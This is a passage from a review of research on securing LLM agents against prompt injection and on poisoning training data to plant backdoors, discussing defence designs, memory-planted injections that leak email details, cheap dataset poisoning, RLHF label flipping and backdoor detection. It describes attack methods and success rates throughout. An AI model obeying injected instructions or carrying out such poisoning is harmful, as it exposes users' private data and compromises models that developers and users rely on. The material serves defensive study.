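Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are even harder to secure, because a planner that cannot see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which Tramèr coauthored, the planner writes out branches for these possibilities in advance. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Fake elements on a web page could still steer it into a branch that suited the attacker, and policies do little to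 prevent this because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

### Agents that do less

Tramèr was the corresponding author of *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). He and his coauthors accept these losses and ask which agents developers can secure now. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose a rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful consequences, and they describe six designs that follow the rule to different degrees.

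| Design | Restriction | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it sits in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, powerless model reads each document and gives a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for its own document wrong |
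| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Corrupt values that the planner passes on unread |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the designs to ten applications. One is an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. With a fixed plan, an injection in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

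Restricting outside text to a narrow format helps only if the format is narrow enough to exclude commands. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* suggests that, for a programming agent, outside documentation be converted into a strict description with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, doubts that this is safe, because a name of that length could still read as a command. The paper's answer to question 120 is still a qualified yes, because it holds that a secure system can be built around a weak model if the developer knows in advance what the system is for.

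Tramèr reportedly co-founded the agent-security company Invariant Labs, which would give him a commercial interest in this research. Three AgentDojo authors and two design-patterns authors listed the company as an affiliation, while Tramèr listed only ETH Zurich. Snyk, a larger security company, bought Invariant Labs in 2025. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences funds a project of Tramèr's on guardrails, the protections that developers put around a model.

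### Injections that wait

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that an attacker could use an injection to tell an agent to wait until the user gave it a task with the tools the attack needed. Such a delay is easy if the agent remembers earlier conversations. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), which Tramèr also co-authored, tested such an attack on a simulated email assistant. A single malicious email left an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory. When the user later discussed a subject such as health or taxes, the assistant sent the details to the attacker.

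Without defences, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% against GPT-5-mini, even after 100 harmless sessions in between. Each rate comes from 60 runs and varies with the type of memory, so small differences mean little. Das and colleagues then tried four defences. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that looks up relevant pieces of old conversations:

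| Defence | Attack success | Average success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Remember only what the user wrote | 5% | 89% |
| Remember nothing from sessions that read outside text | 5% | 71% |
| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Block sending in any session that outside text has reached | 0% | 71% |

Das and colleagues prove that the last defence stops the attack, provided the system tracks all outside text. But the assistant then cannot read the inbox and send a reply in the same session without the user's help, which is much of what people want from an email assistant. If the assistant instead remembers only the user's words, it forgets most of its own earlier suggestions, though this otherwise seems a better compromise.

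The study also complicates question 124. An agent's memories usually go into the system prompt of the next session, the part that models are trained to trust most. If privilege levels worked perfectly, a planted memory would therefore gain authority. The security that privilege levels provide depends on how well the software assigns them to text.

### Design or training?

Training a model to resist injections avoids most of these drawbacks. The agent keeps its tools, nobody has to write policies, and the protection extends to open-ended tasks that can't be planned in advance. This approach is also improving. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos 5, the document describing the model's tests, that the model had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan. In the Sonnet 5 system card, from the same year, Anthropic reported that Sonnet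 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 4.6.

Attack success rates vary greatly with the setting. According to VentureBeat's summary of the February 2026 system card, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 90% by the twelfth, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others, and an attacker who can choose the target will look for the easy ones.

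OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August 2026 update to the system card reported that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks, the kind an email agent faces, succeeded 3.77% of the time. These are averages over OpenAI's own test environments, so they don't measure the chance of a breach in ordinary use. But an attacker can send the same email to a million people at almost no cost, and Willison considers stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade for security software.

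In answer to question 125, adversarial training makes hijacking rarer but does not limit what a successful hijacking can do. The system's design sets that limit, at least for the actions its rules cover. An agent that can move money or read private files should probably have such a limit, even if it makes the agent less useful, and a developer who cannot provide one should give the agent fewer powers. Training is still needed within that limit, because CaMeL can stop the stranger's email from making the agent send the bank statement, but only the quarantined model's own resistance can stop the email from distorting the summary.

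## Poisoned training data and backdoors

### How poison becomes a backdoor

Jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit weaknesses that a finished model already has, whereas poisoning training data creates a new weakness before the model is finished. Suppose that a few hundred web pages contain the same odd string of characters, followed each time by gibberish. During pretraining, the model learns to write gibberish after that string. The string appears nowhere else in the data, so no other examples counteract this training, and the model's other answers hardly change. The string is now the trigger of a backdoor, and the developer's tests will look normal unless they happen to include it.

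An attacker who poisons training data has less control than a jailbreaker. They usually can't query the model while they prepare, and the developer's later training may undo the poisoning. But if a backdoor survives, anybody who knows the trigger can use it without searching for a prompt. Some poisoning needs no trigger, for example when an attacker wants a chatbot to recommend one brand of printer to everybody.

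In section 3.6 of the agenda, Anwar and colleagues pose six questions about this:

- how to study the poisoning of pretraining without paying for pretraining, and how to defend against it (126)
- which training stage is the most vulnerable, and why (127)
- whether larger models are more exposed (128)
- whether an attacker can plant a behaviour merely by describing it (129)
- whether images, or encodings such as base64, can carry poison (130)
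- how to detect backdoors in a trained model and make it unlearn them (131)

Anwar and colleagues cite Tramèr's work on all of these except questions 129 and 130.

### What 60 dollars buys

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses belong to domains that their owners have let lapse, so a stranger can buy the domain and serve a different image. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) priced the domains that were for sale. They found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images.

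Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains for each dataset, served only an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. To test the effect on a trained model, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M. Attacks meant to get a chosen image misclassified succeeded 60% of the time, and those meant to make a safety filter flag it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

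Anwar and colleagues write that an attacker can poison large vision models for $60, but this conflates two results. The $60 buys access to the data, while the experiment with trained models assumed a budget of $1,000. The attacker needs the larger budget because they cannot change the captions and must find pictures whose captions already suit the attack. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that such poisoning works in LLM pretraining, though they thought it probably would.

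Text has a similar weak point because Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot can stay in it after editors have removed the edit from the site. Randomising the schedule or delaying new edits would help. For images, the maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of every file so that downloaders can detect swapped files, but this also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. Six of the datasets adopted the recommended checks, but three others that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

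### Mislabelled preferences

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest annotator in RLHF. The annotator adds a trigger to some harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The reward model learns from each comparison by reducing this loss:

−log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))

Here x is the prompt, r is an answer's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so the loss is the negative logarithm of the usual RLHF preference probability. Suppose the reward model scores a safe answer at 1 and a harmful one at −1. With the correct label, the score difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If the annotator swaps the labels, the difference is −2, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is about 2.13. Each comparison pushes the scores with a strength of one minus the probability,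 so the swapped label pushes about seven times as hard, and it pushes the harmful answer's score up.

If the swapped labels were scattered at random, unaltered labels on similar prompts would mostly outweigh them. The trigger lets the reward model fit both sets of labels by scoring responses as usual when the trigger is absent and reversing its rankings when the trigger is present.

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, 212 in all, lowered the reward models' accuracy on prompts with the trigger. Accuracy fell from 73% to about 43% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 76% to 45% for one with 13 billion. It barely changed on prompts without the trigger.

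The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. In the final stage of RLHF, it writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker influences only the prompts and, through the reward model, the scores. At both sizes, Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, which they thought might be impractical, though about 3% was enough when they trained for longer or limited the attack to one topic. They also assumed that the developer reuses the same prompts in both stages and never checks the labels, both of which help the attacker.

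Other researchers had attacked instruction tuning with only about 100 poisoned examples, but the effects were narrow, such as making the model negative about a chosen name. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 5% or 10% of the supervised finetuning data and nothing else, the backdoor did not spread to new kinds of request. They concluded that RLHF is harder to poison, but that a successful attack on it produces a more general backdoor. Anwar and colleagues repeat this conclusion in their discussion of question 127.

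### Poisoning from the start

Anwar and colleagues suggested finetuning as a stand-in for pretraining because they estimated that pretraining even the smallest Llama-2 model would cost about $300,000. Six months later, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), with Tramèr as one of three senior authors, pretrained models at a reduced scale. The models had 604 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The team then finetuned them on clean data to be helpful and safe chatbots.

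| Planted effect | Trigger | After safety finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Revealing the private prompt | Yes | Survived, and above 1 billion parameters beat a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety, though answers often became incoherent |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Survived |

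The attack that makes a model produce gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. An attacker could plausibly reach the higher poisoning rate too, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that edits to Wikipedia alone could affect 0.27% of the dataset they drew on.

The failed jailbreak seems to contradict an earlier study of "sleeper agents" by Evan Hubinger and others, which Anwar and colleagues cite as evidence that safety finetuning does little to remove a backdoor. Hubinger's team planted their backdoors after pretraining, by finetuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues planted the jailbreak backdoor during pretraining, with sparser malicious data, and safety finetuning overwrote it. But their models saw only about 5% of the usual training data and may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern, so the result is not very reassuring.

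### A percentage or a fixed number?

If an attack needs to poison 0.1% of the documents, it requires a million poisoned documents in a dataset of a billion, and ten million in a dataset ten times larger. Few attackers could plant that many. If the attack instead needs a fixed number, a few hundred documents are enough for either dataset.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. The team pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the largest more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents made the model answer a trigger with gibberish, but 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training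 tokens. Tramèr is not an author of the paper, but Carlini is.

Souly and colleagues also tried the kind of stand-in that Anwar and colleagues had proposed in question 126. They continued pretraining a half-trained model that its developers had published, and planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

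In another experiment, they finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. Supervised finetuning alone apparently produced a fairly general jailbreak backdoor, which weakens the contrast that Rando and Tramèr had drawn.

The most vulnerable stage may therefore depend mostly on who can reach the data. Anyone can publish a web page that might end up in the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues point out that access to the later stages allows stronger attacks, but that developers often check and curate those smaller datasets.

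### Harmful behaviour and larger models

Making a chatbot produce gibberish does limited damage. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 2025 study, claims the finding only for simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training, or whether more complex behaviours would need more poisoned documents.

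Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly tested both in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appeared, the agents could run a harmful command chosen by the attacker. With one kind of trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. With another kind, the figures were 2% and about 10%. In a single training run with the poison cut to 2,500 documents, the second kind worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The 250 documents that are enough to make a model produce gibberish would probably not be enough for this attack.

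Their work also bears on question 129. Anwar and colleagues had described a model that was trained on text saying an AI called Pangolin answers in German, and then wrote German when asked to play Pangolin. They wondered if an attacker could plant harmful behaviour the same way. Hu and colleagues found that descriptions of the behaviour generally worked better than demonstrations of it, so a filter that checks only for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective kind of poisoned data.

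Their agents became more vulnerable with size, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a bias towards one named entity over another, caused by poison in public web discussions. Instruction tuning left about 40% of this bias in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Question 128 probably has no single answer, because the effect of size seems to vary with the behaviour and the later training.

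None of these studies tested a harmful backdoor in a fully trained model of the largest size. Zhang and colleagues repeated the agenda's proposal that developers investigate this by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs. The Gaperon models, with up to 24 billion parameters, come close to this, since their pretraining data included triggers that make them switch language. The language model studies here all used only text, so they leave question 130 open.

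### Finding and removing backdoors

Shortly before the agenda came out, Tramèr's group ran a competition to find hidden triggers. The organisers poisoned five copies of a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, using a poisoning rate of 25% to make the backdoors strong (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). For each copy, contestants had to find a string of up to 15 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, that made the model's answers as harmful as possible.

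Twelve teams made valid submissions. The models' combined score, where lower means more harmful, was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the real ones. The winning team reached −33.4. The runner-up found one trigger exactly and another except for an exclamation mark. For one model, the winners found a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. A string that makes a model produce harmful answers is therefore not proof of a backdoor, since it may be an ordinary jailbreak.

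The best two teams compared the five copies to see which tokens the poisoning had changed most. Rando and colleagues note that a defender will seldom have several such copies. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner that does not need them. The scanner has the suspect model generate text freely, since it may repeat some of the poisoned data it has memorised.

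According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still pass that test about 5% of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Such tools are needed because, according to a warning relayed by Schneier (2026) in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, anyone who edits an open-weight model can leave a backdoor that ordinary checks miss.

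A trigger is harder to catch this way when it is a topic instead of a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely written texts was related to the backdoor.

Adaptive attacks are a problem here too. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights of small finetuned models, without running them, in all 14 ordinary cases. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it, and in half of those the backdoor still worked every time.

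A defender who can't find the trigger may still notice when it fires. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that patterns in a model's internal activity almost perfectly separate prompts with a trigger from those without one. But the patterns that reveal the trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so suppressing them may not disable the backdoor. Removing the backdoor could also harm the model's ordinary abilities. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied the Gaperon models. They compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The overlap they report works out at between three and six heads, and they hope defenders can exploit it.

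The removal method in *BackFlush* (2026) cut the success rate of backdoors from 95–99% to below 1% while preserving the quality of the model's text. Its detection method relies on the finding that a new backdoor is easier to add to a model that already has some. The researchers tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model by comparing it with a clean copy, which a defender may not have.
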